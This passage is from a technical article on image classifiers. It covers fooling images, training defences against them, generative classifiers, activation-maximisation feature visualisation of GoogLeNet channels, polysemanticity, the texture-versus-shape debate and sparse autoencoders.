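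Dujmović and colleagues then chose rival labels that shared a pattern's obvious features. For a glowing orange curve that AlexNet labelled "volcano", the rivals were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People's agreement with AlexNet over ten such patterns fell to 28.5%, where guessing would give 25%. People evidently notice the colours and curves but find that they fit many objects about equally well. AlexNet was over 99% confident when choosing among all 1,000 labels.

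Nguyen and colleagues made a third kind of fooling image by activation maximisation, using gradients to raise the softmax probability of a class. These images were mostly unrecognisable but also reached 99.99% confidence. They then added a regularisation that moved the picture 1% of the way towards the average ImageNet image at every step. The results were more recognisable, and mean confidence fell to 98.6%. With more blurring, some pictures were clearer but many classes never reached 99%, so a picture that people find more recognisable can score lower than an unrecognisable one.

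### Why dogs and cats were hardest

AlexNet was least confident in the regular patterns for classes 157 to 286, which are mostly dogs and cats. Nguyen and colleagues offered two explanations, which could both be true.

The first is that ImageNet has far more pictures of dogs and cats than of most other kinds of thing, so AlexNet may have more units for them and may have overfitted less on them, relying less on accidental features of its training pictures. If so, larger datasets should make networks harder to fool.

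The second explanation is that softmax makes high confidence hard to reach when a class has many similar classes. A champion for "Japanese spaniel" has to score high on that breed and low on similar ones, such as "Blenheim spaniel". If a furry pattern raises the logits of all 118 dog breeds to the same value, no breed can get a probability above 1/118, or about 0.8%, however high that value is.

The second explanation looks stronger, because it follows from the formula and doesn't require AlexNet to have learned dogs better than other things. Logits would help to separate the two explanations, but Nguyen and colleagues reported probabilities instead. If softmax is the reason, the dog patterns should have high logits for several dog classes, which lower one another's probabilities, whereas the logits should be low if AlexNet really is harder to fool about dogs.

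### Patterns that fool more than one network

If the patterns exploited only the quirks of one network, they shouldn't work on another. Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of the same ImageNet network that differed only in their random starting weights, evolved patterns on each, and tested them on the other. The copies gave the same top label to 64.4% of the patterns, but both assigned that label at least 99% confidence for only 6.1%. For two digit-recognition networks, the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%.

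Agreement was lower between networks with different designs. GoogLeNet, a more accurate network, gave 17.3% of AlexNet's patterns the same label as AlexNet did, and AlexNet matched GoogLeNet's label on 20.7% of GoogLeNet's patterns. With 1,000 labels, random choices would match about 0.1% of the time, so the networks must have some features in common, presumably because they were trained on the same pictures.

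Using several networks at once gave only limited protection against such patterns. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three networks of different designs and evolved patterns to score highly on that average. After 4,000 generations, 231 classes had patterns with an average confidence of at least 90%, which requires at least 70% from each network.

Meaningless-looking patterns can also be real clues in the training data. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), Carter, Jain and colleagues took CIFAR-10 photographs and kept only the 5% of pixels that mattered most to a network's answer. The networks labelled these pixels as accurately as the full photographs, and slightly more confidently. New networks trained only on such pixels did nearly as well on pixels from test photographs. Unlike Nguyen's patterns, these pixels come unaltered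 from real photographs.

The first network's answer determined which pixels stayed, so their arrangement may itself reveal the label. The dots were also quite specific to one network: one network labelled its own dots with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design reached only 25.8%. This looks similar to the partial transfer of the evolved patterns.

### Training with a "fooling image" class

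An obvious remedy is to train the network on fooling images with their own label. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network, evolved patterns that fooled it, and trained a new network with those patterns added to the training set as an extra class. They then evolved patterns to try to fool the new network.

For digits, they trained 15 networks in sequence this way, adding fresh fooling images each time. The median confidence for new patterns dropped to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but was back at 99.15% for the fifteenth. By then the extra class made up about a quarter of the training set.

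Retraining worked much better on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images as an extra class, about seven times as many images as an ordinary class has, and retrained the network once. Median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers suspected that CPPN patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. To check what the network had learned, they tested it on 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, and it put 45 of them in the extra class. It had learned to detect the general style of CPPN pictures, which makes new fooling images hard to evolve but also causes the network to reject pictures that people can recognise.

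Gupta and colleagues repeated the retraining and found far less protection. AlexNet's median confidence in new patterns fell only from 90.81% to 83.97%, and that of ResNet-50, a more modern convolutional network, rose from 51.62% to 60.05%. However, they retrained only the final layer, while Nguyen and colleagues trained the whole network. With the other layers frozen, the extra label can only use new combinations of existing features. Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that retraining gives no meaningful resilience is therefore too broad.

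Networks are still trained on stand-ins for unfamiliar images, which *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) calls a "widely adopted strategy". Like Hein's noise training, most versions now lower the network's confidence on the stand-ins instead of giving them a label.

### Likely labels and likely pictures

Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation for fooling images rests on the difference between discriminative and generative models. A discriminative model, such as AlexNet, learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label $y$ given a picture $x$. A generative model learns how probable the pictures themselves are. Bayes' rule connects the two:

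$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y) \, p(y)}{p(x)}$$

Suppose two classes, starfish and baseball, are equally common, and a strange pattern has a probability of $10^{-9}$ among starfish pictures and $10^{-12}$ among baseball pictures. Bayes' rule gives "starfish" a probability of 99.9%, although the pattern is extremely unlikely in either class. A model that estimates only $p(y \mid x)$ can't detect this and discount its answer, because doing so requires an estimate of $p(x)$.

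AlexNet divides the space of all possible pictures into regions, one for each label, and a region can be vastly larger than the part of it that contains training photographs. Far from a region's borders, AlexNet's confidence can be high even where there are no training photographs nearby. The theorem about scaled-up inputs describes an extreme case.

In 2014, generative models couldn't handle ImageNet, so Nguyen and colleagues left the idea untested. Schott, Rauber and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018). They trained one generative model per digit and labelled each picture with the digit whose model gave it the highest likelihood. Starting from noise, they used gradients to search for pictures that a classifier would label with at least 90% confidence. Ordinary networks labelled unrecognisable pictures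 this confidently, but the generative classifier didn't.

Bayes' rule wasn't enough by itself, though. Suppose that the score for a picture, on a logarithmic scale, is −50 for the digit 3 and −60 for the other nine digits. All ten are terrible fits, but dividing by the total gives "3" a probability of 99.96%. Schott and colleagues added a small constant $\eta$ to every term:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_y(x)} + \eta}{\sum_c \left( e^{\alpha \ell_c(x)} + \eta \right)}$$

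Here $\ell_y(x)$ is the log-likelihood score for digit $y$ and $\alpha$ is a scale factor. If $\eta$ is 0.001 and the scaled scores are those in the example, $\eta$ is much larger than every other term and each digit gets a probability of 10%. The same change did not help ordinary networks, so the benefit came partly from the generative scores. But a preliminary version for CIFAR-10 was only 54% accurate.

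A more basic problem is that generative models can assign high likelihoods to pictures unlike their training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles and measured the likelihood of new pictures in bits per pixel value, where lower means likelier. CIFAR-10 test photographs averaged 3.464 and photographs of house numbers averaged 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in a picture, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model assigned a typical house number roughly $2^{3300}$ times the likelihood of a typical CIFAR-10 picture. A model trained on ImageNet also assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to ImageNet pictures.

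Simplicity seems to be a large part of the reason. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simple images always got the highest likelihoods and complex ones tended to get the lowest. Diffusion models, a newer and common kind of image generator, have the same tendency. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for the images these models rate as most likely and found blank images, blurry images and cartoon-like drawings, even though the training data had no cartoons. CPPN patterns are regular and therefore fairly simple, so under Nguyen's proposal a low $p(x)$ might expose the static but miss the CPPN patterns.

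The most likely outcome can be an unusual one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads, but so many sequences have about 60 heads that the result is almost always one of those. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed checking whether a picture's likelihood is typical of the training data, which treats a likelihood that is too high as suspicious, as well as one that is too low. The test caught several of the difficult cases. *Input complexity* also got good results by correcting the likelihood for how complex the picture is.

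Generative classifiers have improved since then. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that they cope better than ordinary classifiers when test pictures differ from the training data in realistic ways, but that running them still takes an impractical amount of computation. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) uses less computation by adding a generative element to ordinary training. Given a random CIFAR-10 photograph and a random house number, the resulting network assigned lower confidence to the house number 94.87% of the time, compared with 88.40% after ordinary training. The gain was only about one percentage point for photographs of CIFAR-100's classes, which are more similar to CIFAR-10's. Neither result involves pictures evolved to fool the network.

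### Fooling newer networks

Gupta and colleagues did test newer networks on evolved pictures. They also introduced a much simpler search, SPOOF, which starts with a black picture, changes one random colour value of one random pixel, and keeps the change if the confidence in the chosen label rises. The table shows median confidence after 50,000 tries per class:

| Network | Regular patterns | Pixel noise | SPOOF | Pixels that SPOOF changed |
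|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.15% | 99.91% | 96.85% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.82% | 79.51% | 98.02% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 92.41% | 99.49% | 99.61% | 3.62% |

ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that doesn't rely on stacks of convolutions, was the easiest to fool with noise. With only 8,000 tries per class, as in the 2014 experiment, its median confidence was 95.08%, compared with 25.89% for AlexNet and 28.67% for ResNet-50. Layer normalisation keeps a vision transformer's logits bounded, so fooling images don't require logits that can grow without limit. Neither ResNet-50 nor ViT-B/16 is among the newest classifiers, so the results don't settle how the best current ones would do.

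Models without a fixed list of labels have fooling images too. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) used gradients to find one picture that CLIP would match to the titles of ten famous paintings at once. They repeatedly raised whichever of the ten similarities was lowest. CLIP gave the real paintings similarities between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles, while the unrecognisable picture scored 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten.

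CLIP couldn't give a high probability to any one of the ten titles for this picture, because the picture fits them all about equally well. The picture is a problem for image search, where CLIP ranks pictures without a softmax over a list of labels. In a search for the *Mona Lisa*, it would rank above the real painting.

Models that answer questions about pictures can at least say that something isn't there. *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (2024) tested some of these models on random noise that nobody had optimised to mislead them. The right answer was always "no", and the models gave it about 70% of the time on questions about an object's location, but only about 15% of the time on questions about visual context.

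## Dog fur, balls and cars: what single channels of GoogLeNet respond to

The searches for fooling images scored each picture by the label the network gave it at the end. A similar search can target one channel in the middle of the network, where there is no softmax or list of labels. *Feature Visualization* includes pictures made this way for every channel of GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. Most of the network's layers are named mixed3a through mixed5b, with "mixed" referring to how each layer applies filters of several sizes side by side and joins the results.

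Channel 143 of mixed4a responds mostly to fur, and once responded to a spoon, though it had seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. Channel 9 of mixed5a responds to many kinds of ball, and channel 55 of mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and cars.

### Activation maximisation step by step

The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from a cell in its visual cortex, and found that the cell fired strongly for a bar of light at a certain position and angle. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe activation maximisation as the same approach applied to artificial networks. They credit it to a 2009 report by Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. An artificial network has the advantage that one can compute the best stimulus instead of guessing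 at it:

1. Choose an objective $a(x)$, the number to be raised. For channel $z$ it is the sum of the channel's activations $A$ over all positions, $a(x) = \sum_{i,j} A_{i,j,z}(x)$.
2. Fill a picture $x$ with random noise.
3. Move the pixels a small step along the gradient of $a$.
4. Repeat step 3 until the activation is high enough or a set number of steps has passed.

Other objectives, such as a class logit or the whole layer that DeepDream uses, change only step 1.

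Searching ImageNet for the photographs that activate a channel most is simpler than optimising a picture, but the results are harder to interpret because photographs contain many things at once. If a channel responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, it's unclear whether the bird or the branch is responsible. Everything that optimisation adds to a picture is there to raise the activation.

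The top photographs can also miss some of what a channel responds to. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) studied a network nearly identical to AlexNet and found a channel whose nine top photographs all showed dogs' faces. When they pointed a webcam at a flowery blanket, the channel responded to the flowers. The optimised pictures partly showed this response, but none of the nine photographs contained flowers.

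### Why the plain version produces noise

The algorithm mostly fails when used exactly as described above. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a picture optimised for the "bell pepper" output of a version of AlexNet. The network labels it "bell pepper", but a person sees only fine-grained noise. According to *Feature Visualization*, a long enough search tends to also produce some of what the channel really detects, but the noise dominates.

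Part of the explanation seems to be that networks shrink the picture as they process it. One way to do this is with a filter that has a stride of 2, meaning it moves two pixels at a time instead of one. If the filter is three pixels wide, it covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so pixels 3 and 5 are covered twice and pixels 2, 4 and 6 only once. If all the weights are equal, the gradient is twice as large at pixels 3 and 5 as at their neighbours. In two dimensions the gradients are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, so each gradient step adds a faint grid to the picture, whatever the channel responds to.

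Pooling has a similar effect. Max pooling, the most common form, keeps only the largest activation in each small block, so the gradient flows back only to that position.

Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest another cause. Natural photographs have much more contrast in broad patterns than in fine ones, so the filters for broad patterns in a network's first layer respond more strongly. The five edge filters for the broadest patterns had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five finest. To use both kinds of filter, the next layer may need weights about 17 times as large for the fine ones. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it would favour fine patterns by the same factor.

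Neither explanation requires the network to rely on such noise when it classifies photographs. The noisy pictures are closely related to adversarial examples, which are photographs with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a network mislabel them. The network does respond to the noisy pictures, but such pictures would practically never occur.

### Keeping the noise out

Most of the progress since 2009 has come from better regularisation. The useful methods fall between no regularisation, which produces noise, and the strongest possible kind, which allows only pictures from the dataset and so amounts to searching through them.

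**Frequency penalties** discourage fine detail directly. A common one is total variation, which adds up how much each pixel differs from the one below it and the one to its right:

$$TV(x) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2}$$

The search then maximises $a(x) - \lambda \, TV(x)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A faint checkerboard whose neighbouring pixels differ by 0.1 costs about 0.14 per pixel. A smooth fade from black to white across 224 pixels costs only about 0.0045 per pixel, although its overall contrast is ten times as large. Blurring the picture slightly after each step has much the same effect. The drawback is that real edges are also fine detail, so these methods weaken them along with the noise. (A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly spares edges, does a bit better.)

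Yosinski and colleagues combined blurring with three other constraints: shrinking all pixel values slightly at each step, blanking out the faintest pixels, and blanking out those that contributed least to the activation. They tried 300 random combinations of settings. The one they considered best overall shrank the pixel values slightly, blurred the image every four steps, and blanked out no pixels.

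Random transformations shift, rotate or resize the picture a little before each step. If a pattern alternates between light and dark at every pixel, moving it by one pixel swaps the light and dark, so a change that strengthens the channel's response at one step can weaken it at another. A patch of fur 50 pixels wide hardly changes when it moves by one pixel. The search therefore favours patterns that still activate the channel after small movements.

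**Learned priors** use a second network that has learned what photographs look like. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture. The search then adjusts the code $h$ instead of the pixels:

$$h \leftarrow h + \eta \, \frac{\partial a(G(h))}{\partial h}$$

where $G(h)$ is the generator's picture. This gives the most realistic results of all, but it can be hard to tell what came from the classifier and what came from the generator. That is a serious problem for a channel like 143. A generator that has only ever drawn whole dogs could easily turn a response to fur into a picture of a dog.

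**A decorrelated Fourier basis** changes how the search represents the picture. Any picture is a sum of waves, from broad to very fine, and the search can adjust the strength of each wave instead of the value of each pixel. *Feature Visualization* rescales the waves so that they all have equal energy in natural images. If $x_f$ is the strength of a wave in the picture, $c_f$ is the number that the search adjusts and $s_f$ is the wave's usual strength, then

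$$x_f = s_f \, c_f \quad \text{and a step changes } x_f \text{ by } \; \eta \, s_f^2 \, \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_f}$$

The scale appears twice, once in the gradient and once in converting $c_f$ back to $x_f$, so if a fine wave is usually a tenth as strong as a broad one, the same gradient changes it a hundred times more slowly. The method separates colours in a similar way, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together in photographs.

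Changing the basis doesn't alter which pictures have the highest activation, only which ones the search reaches first. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether this just speeds up the search or also acts as a kind of regularisation. The search kept improving for as long as it ran, which fits a simple speed-up, but the change of basis reduced the noise even with every other method turned off, which fits regularisation.

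Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* combine the Fourier basis with random transformations. Each took 2,560 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size separately for every number it adjusts, at a learning rate of 0.05. (Adam largely cancels differences in the size of the gradient, so the fine wave in the example would move roughly ten times more slowly, not a hundred.) Every step first transformed the picture as follows:

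1. Pad it by 16 pixels on each side.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Resize it by a random factor of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

The method has changed little. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) used the Fourier basis, the same kinds of transformation and 1,000 steps in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, which covers three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. For the transformer, they treated each number in a layer's description of an image patch as a channel and combined its values across all the patches. In MobileNet, a small convolutional network, early channels produced edges, middle channels produced honeycombs and grids, and later channels produced fur and eyes. The transformer's earliest layers produced dots, lines and stripes,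 so the method also works without convolutions.

### Channel 143 and the spoon

A single optimised picture can mislead because it shows only one way to activate a channel strongly. The first picture for channel 143 of mixed4a, for example, had a pair of eyes and edges that all curved downwards, which would naturally suggest that the channel detects the top of a dog's head. Starting again from different noise often doesn't help, because many starting points lead to similar pictures.

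*Feature Visualization* dealt with this by optimising several pictures at once and rewarding them for being different. To compare pictures, it computes a Gram matrix for each one, a table with an entry for every pair of channels in the layer:

$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} A_{x,y,i} \cdot A_{x,y,j}$$

An entry is large if channels $i$ and $j$ respond strongly at the same positions. The sum runs over the whole picture, so the table records which patterns occur together but not where. The diversity term is then minus the total cosine similarity between the tables of different pictures $a$ and $b$:

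$$C = -\sum_{a} \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a) \cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_a) \rVert \, \lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_b) \rVert}$$

Here "vec" just writes a table out as one long list. The search maximises $C$ together with the channel's activation.

Suppose a layer has only two channels, one for fur and one for eyes, and each picture has a single position. Two pictures that both activate the channels at (2, 2) have identical tables, so their similarity is 1 and $C$ is −2, because the sum counts each pair twice. Removing the eyes from one picture changes its activations to (2, 0) and its table from four 4s to one 4 and three 0s. The similarity falls to 0.5 and $C$ rises to −1. The search will therefore remove the eyes from one picture if the target channel's activation doesn't depend on them.

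This is roughly what happened with channel 143. Some of the new pictures had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, but all of them had fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed that the channel responds to fur texture. One showed a spoon with a colour and texture close enough to dog fur to activate the channel.

The new pictures show that the channel can respond without eyes, but they don't rule out that eyes affect its response. The diversity term can also add irrelevant details to the pictures, because it pushes them to differ from one another. *Feature Visualization* gives eyes as an example of such a detail.

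Channel 143's response to the spoon is a small case of pattern projection. The channel responded because the spoon's surface resembled fur. A forced choice can't explain the response, because GoogLeNet's channels pass through ReLU and channel 143 could have output 0 everywhere on the spoon. GoogLeNet didn't necessarily label the spoon a dog, since the label also depends on many other channels.

Fur is only part of a dog, but it is useful evidence for one. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced the connections between GoogLeNet's channels and found that the network assembles dog heads from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, describe how detecting a floppy ear raises the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle".

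### Channels for many balls, and for cats and cars

Channel 9 of mixed5a, a later layer, responds to more than one kind of ball. The plain search produced one kind, and the diversity term produced several that look quite different from one another. ImageNet has separate classes for golf balls, soccer balls and baseballs, and a single channel for balls in general helps with all of them. Yosinski and colleagues found an even clearer mismatch with the labels in their network, where one channel responded to the faces of people, cats and lions, although ImageNet has no class for faces.

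The pictures for channel 9 don't separate the types of ball very cleanly. Ideally one picture would show soccer balls and another golf balls, but the diversity term only requires the pictures to differ, so it can split a feature in unnatural ways. Methods that first sort real photographs into groups can separate the types better.

Channel 55 of mixed4e is stranger, because its pictures showed cats, foxes and cars when the diversity term was used. They contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars. Because these patterns are quite separate, Olah and colleagues rejected in *Zoom In* the kind of explanation in which the channel responds to some subtle feature shared by cats and cars, such as a pair of round shiny things side by side. They call a channel that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic.

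One proposed explanation for why a channel responds to unrelated things is that the network has more features to represent than it has channels, so it spreads features over combinations of channels. This is called superposition. Suppose a layer has two channels but needs three features. It could represent whiskers as activations of (1, 0), headlights as (0, 1) and furry legs as (0.7, 0.7). The next layer could still tell the three apart, but each channel would respond to two unrelated things. The arrangement fails when whiskers and headlights appear together, because their total of (1, 1) is the same as a stronger activation for furry legs. Few photographs combine a cat's face with the front of a car, so training would rarely penalise this mistake.

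Polysemantic channels make a network much harder to understand. If a channel with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relationships. Polysemantic channels also raise the question of whether channels are the right thing to visualise. *Feature Visualization* also tried random combinations of channels and found that the results often made sense, but less often than for single channels. Some deliberate combinations worked well, such as adding a "black and white" channel to a "mosaic" channel, which gave a black-and-white mosaic.

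### Texture or shape?

If a channel that seemed to detect heads really detects fur, perhaps the whole network recognises dogs by their fur. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made an influential case for something like this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the textures of another, to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflict. The best-known image shows a cat with the skin of an elephant, which ResNet-50 labelled "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%.

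People and networks then sorted the images into 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, AlexNet 42.9% and ResNet-50 22.1%. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet with every photograph repainted in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer helped. Its share of shape answers rose to 81%. So the preference for texture wasn't built into the network's design, and probably arose because texture is usually enough to classify a photograph. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but only 10.0% of the repainted ones.

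Later researchers have questioned what the conflict test measures. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the "textures" also contained colours and pieces of outline, and that they covered the background as well as the object. Human participants answered by clicking icons of the objects' outlines, which may have biased them towards shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that a ratio does not show how well a network does overall. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same score as one that gets 80% and 20%. When networks could use all of ImageNet's labels on the conflict images, they identified only 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures.

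Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape they cut photographs into a grid and shuffled the pieces, with a 3-by-3 grid for overall shape and a 6-by-6 grid for local shape. To reduce texture they used a bilateral filter. The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each kept:

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
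|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

ResNet-50 with basic training did far worse on images shuffled in small pieces than on filtered ones, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. The comparison isn't quite even, because in their measurements a nearly identical filter left about half of the texture in place, while the 6-by-6 shuffle removed more than 80% of the shape information. Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the pieces meet. In addition, a ResNet-50 had labelled most of the photographs with especially high confidence, which may have made the results for that network look better than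 usual.

Kim and colleagues built a new test from 20 classes, ten that people can recognise clearly by shape and ten by texture. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures on average, so they can use both cues. The difference doesn't show that they prefer texture, because the two figures come from different classes.

Older convolutional networks therefore seem to depend on small local details much more than people do, though newer training methods reduce the difference. This is better supported than the claim that convolutional networks are simply texture-biased, which is too strong. Channel 143 alone can't show that GoogLeNet is texture-biased, since other channels in the network clearly respond to shape, such as curves at particular angles. But it fits the more modest claim well, because a patch of fur is a small local detail whether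 or not we call it texture.

### Sparse autoencoders

Recent work tries to avoid polysemantic channels by visualising combinations of channels that a second network has picked out. This network, a sparse autoencoder, takes the list of activations at one position of a layer and learns to rebuild it from a much longer list of features, most of which have to be zero. In the version that Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, used on GoogLeNet, the formulas are

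$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left( W_{enc}(v - b_{dec}) + b_{enc} \right), \qquad v' = W_{dec} \, z + b_{dec}$$

where $v$ is the list of activations, $z$ is the list of features and $v'$ is the reconstruction. The $W$s and $b$s are learned weights and constants, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. In the example with two channels, activations of (0.7, 0.7) would ideally become one active feature for furry legs instead of a bit of whiskers plus a bit of headlights. To picture a feature, one uses its value $z_i$ as the objective in step 1 of activation maximisation and leaves the rest of the algorithm as it is.

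*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) had already shown that this can split channels in GoogLeNet's early layers. One channel that responds to boundaries, more strongly when there is fur on one side, split into a feature for boundaries in general and another for boundaries of fur. Another channel responds to curves in two very different directions. It split into a feature for each direction and a third that still responded to both, but the third weakened as Gorton required the autoencoder to use fewer features. The autoencoders also found features for curves at angles that no single channel covers.

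Bozoukov then trained autoencoders on layers mixed4a to mixed4e, which include the layers of channels 143 and 55. Each autoencoder had 16 times as many features as its layer had channels, with 32 active at a time. In mixed4b, some features responded to animals facing left and others to animals facing right. Features in mixed4d included one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs. The optimised pictures for these layers were often too abstract to interpret alone, so Bozoukov compared them with photographs that activated the same features, and the two usually matched. He doesn't report whether the autoencoder separated channel 55's responses to cats and cars into different features.

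These pictures were only weakly regularised, in *Feature Visualization*'s terms. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, got a more recognisable picture by penalising total variation and large pixel values and applying random transformations. He trained an autoencoder on the last activations of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network adapted to ten ImageNet classes, and optimised a picture for the feature most strongly associated with golf balls. Circular shapes emerged from the noise first, then a golf ball's dimpled surface.

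Sparse features don't always match labels either. One of Flovik's features responded to tower-like structures, both on churches and on old column-shaped petrol pumps. When he suppressed its influence on the network's output, accuracy fell for petrol pumps but hardly changed for churches, which presumably have other distinctive parts, such as steeples and stained glass. Churches and these pumps look somewhat alike, so a single feature for both is easier to understand than one for cats and cars.

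Optimised pictures are one way to show what a sparse feature responds to. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) instead uses the photographs with the highest activations, and describes one feature for several gull-like classes and another for heads and throats across many classes. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats such descriptions as hypotheses to test on a vision transformer. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), changing an image generator's features changed its pictures predictably, which is better evidence than a resemblance between photographs. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to a specialised subject, expanding 768 activations per image patch into 8,192 features. *ADAPT* (2026) applies feature visualisation to language models, adjusting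 the words of a prompt instead of pixels.

The resulting features are not a definitive list of what a network has learned. Flovik found that autoencoders with different random starting weights could learn different sets of features from the same network, although suppressing the main feature for a class had much the same effect each time. The researcher also chooses how many features there are and how many can be active at once. A channel such as 55, by contrast, is a fixed part of GoogLeNet, even though it responds to an odd combination of cats and cars.

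## Dumbbells drawn with arms: pictures of a whole class

In 2015, Mordvintsev and colleagues used activation maximisation to make pictures of dumbbells from a network that could recognise them. The pictures contained dumbbells, but muscular arms were holding them. The researchers concluded that the network had learned to treat the arm as part of a dumbbell. They guessed that this was because none of the training pictures showed a dumbbell without an arm, but they didn't report checking.

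The conclusion is plausible, because training rewards a network for using anything that helps it get the label right. Mordvintsev and colleagues use the example of a fork, which needs a handle and two to four tines but can have any size or colour. The label "fork" doesn't mark which part of the photograph is the fork. Many of ImageNet's photographs include people, although very few of its classes are for people. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), which mapped the activations of GoogLeNet, found that features for people counted as evidence for things that people use, such as hammers and flutes. An arm could be useful evidence for a dumbbell in the same way.

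### How to make a picture of a class

The pictures of fur and balls came from channels in the middle of a network. For a picture of a whole class, one raises the score for its label instead. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did this for a network similar to AlexNet, and believed they were the first to do so for a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They searched for the picture $I$ that maximises

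$$S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

where $S_c$ is the logit for class $c$. The second term is a simple regularisation that adds up the squares of all the pixel values and multiplies the total by $\lambda$. The network's training pictures had their average subtracted, so a value of 0 means an average pixel. The search started from a picture of zeros, and the researchers added the average back at the end.

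A simplified case shows what such a picture contains. If the logit were just a weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(I) = w \cdot I + b$, the best picture would be

$$I = \frac{w}{2\lambda}$$

which is a picture of the weights themselves. Everything with a positive weight would appear in it, whether or not it belongs to the object. Real networks are more complicated, but Simonyan's pictures similarly combined several aspects of a class in one image.

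Mordvintsev and colleagues made a picture of a banana this way, starting from random noise. As with the pictures of single channels, they had to use regularisation, for example by requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated. They were surprised that a network trained only to tell pictures apart contained so much of the information needed to generate them.

### Raising the logit or the probability

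Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit because the probability of a class can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. The derivatives of softmax show how large this effect is. For class $c$ and any other class $j$,

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_c} = p_c (1 - p_c), \qquad \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_j} = -p_c \, p_j$$

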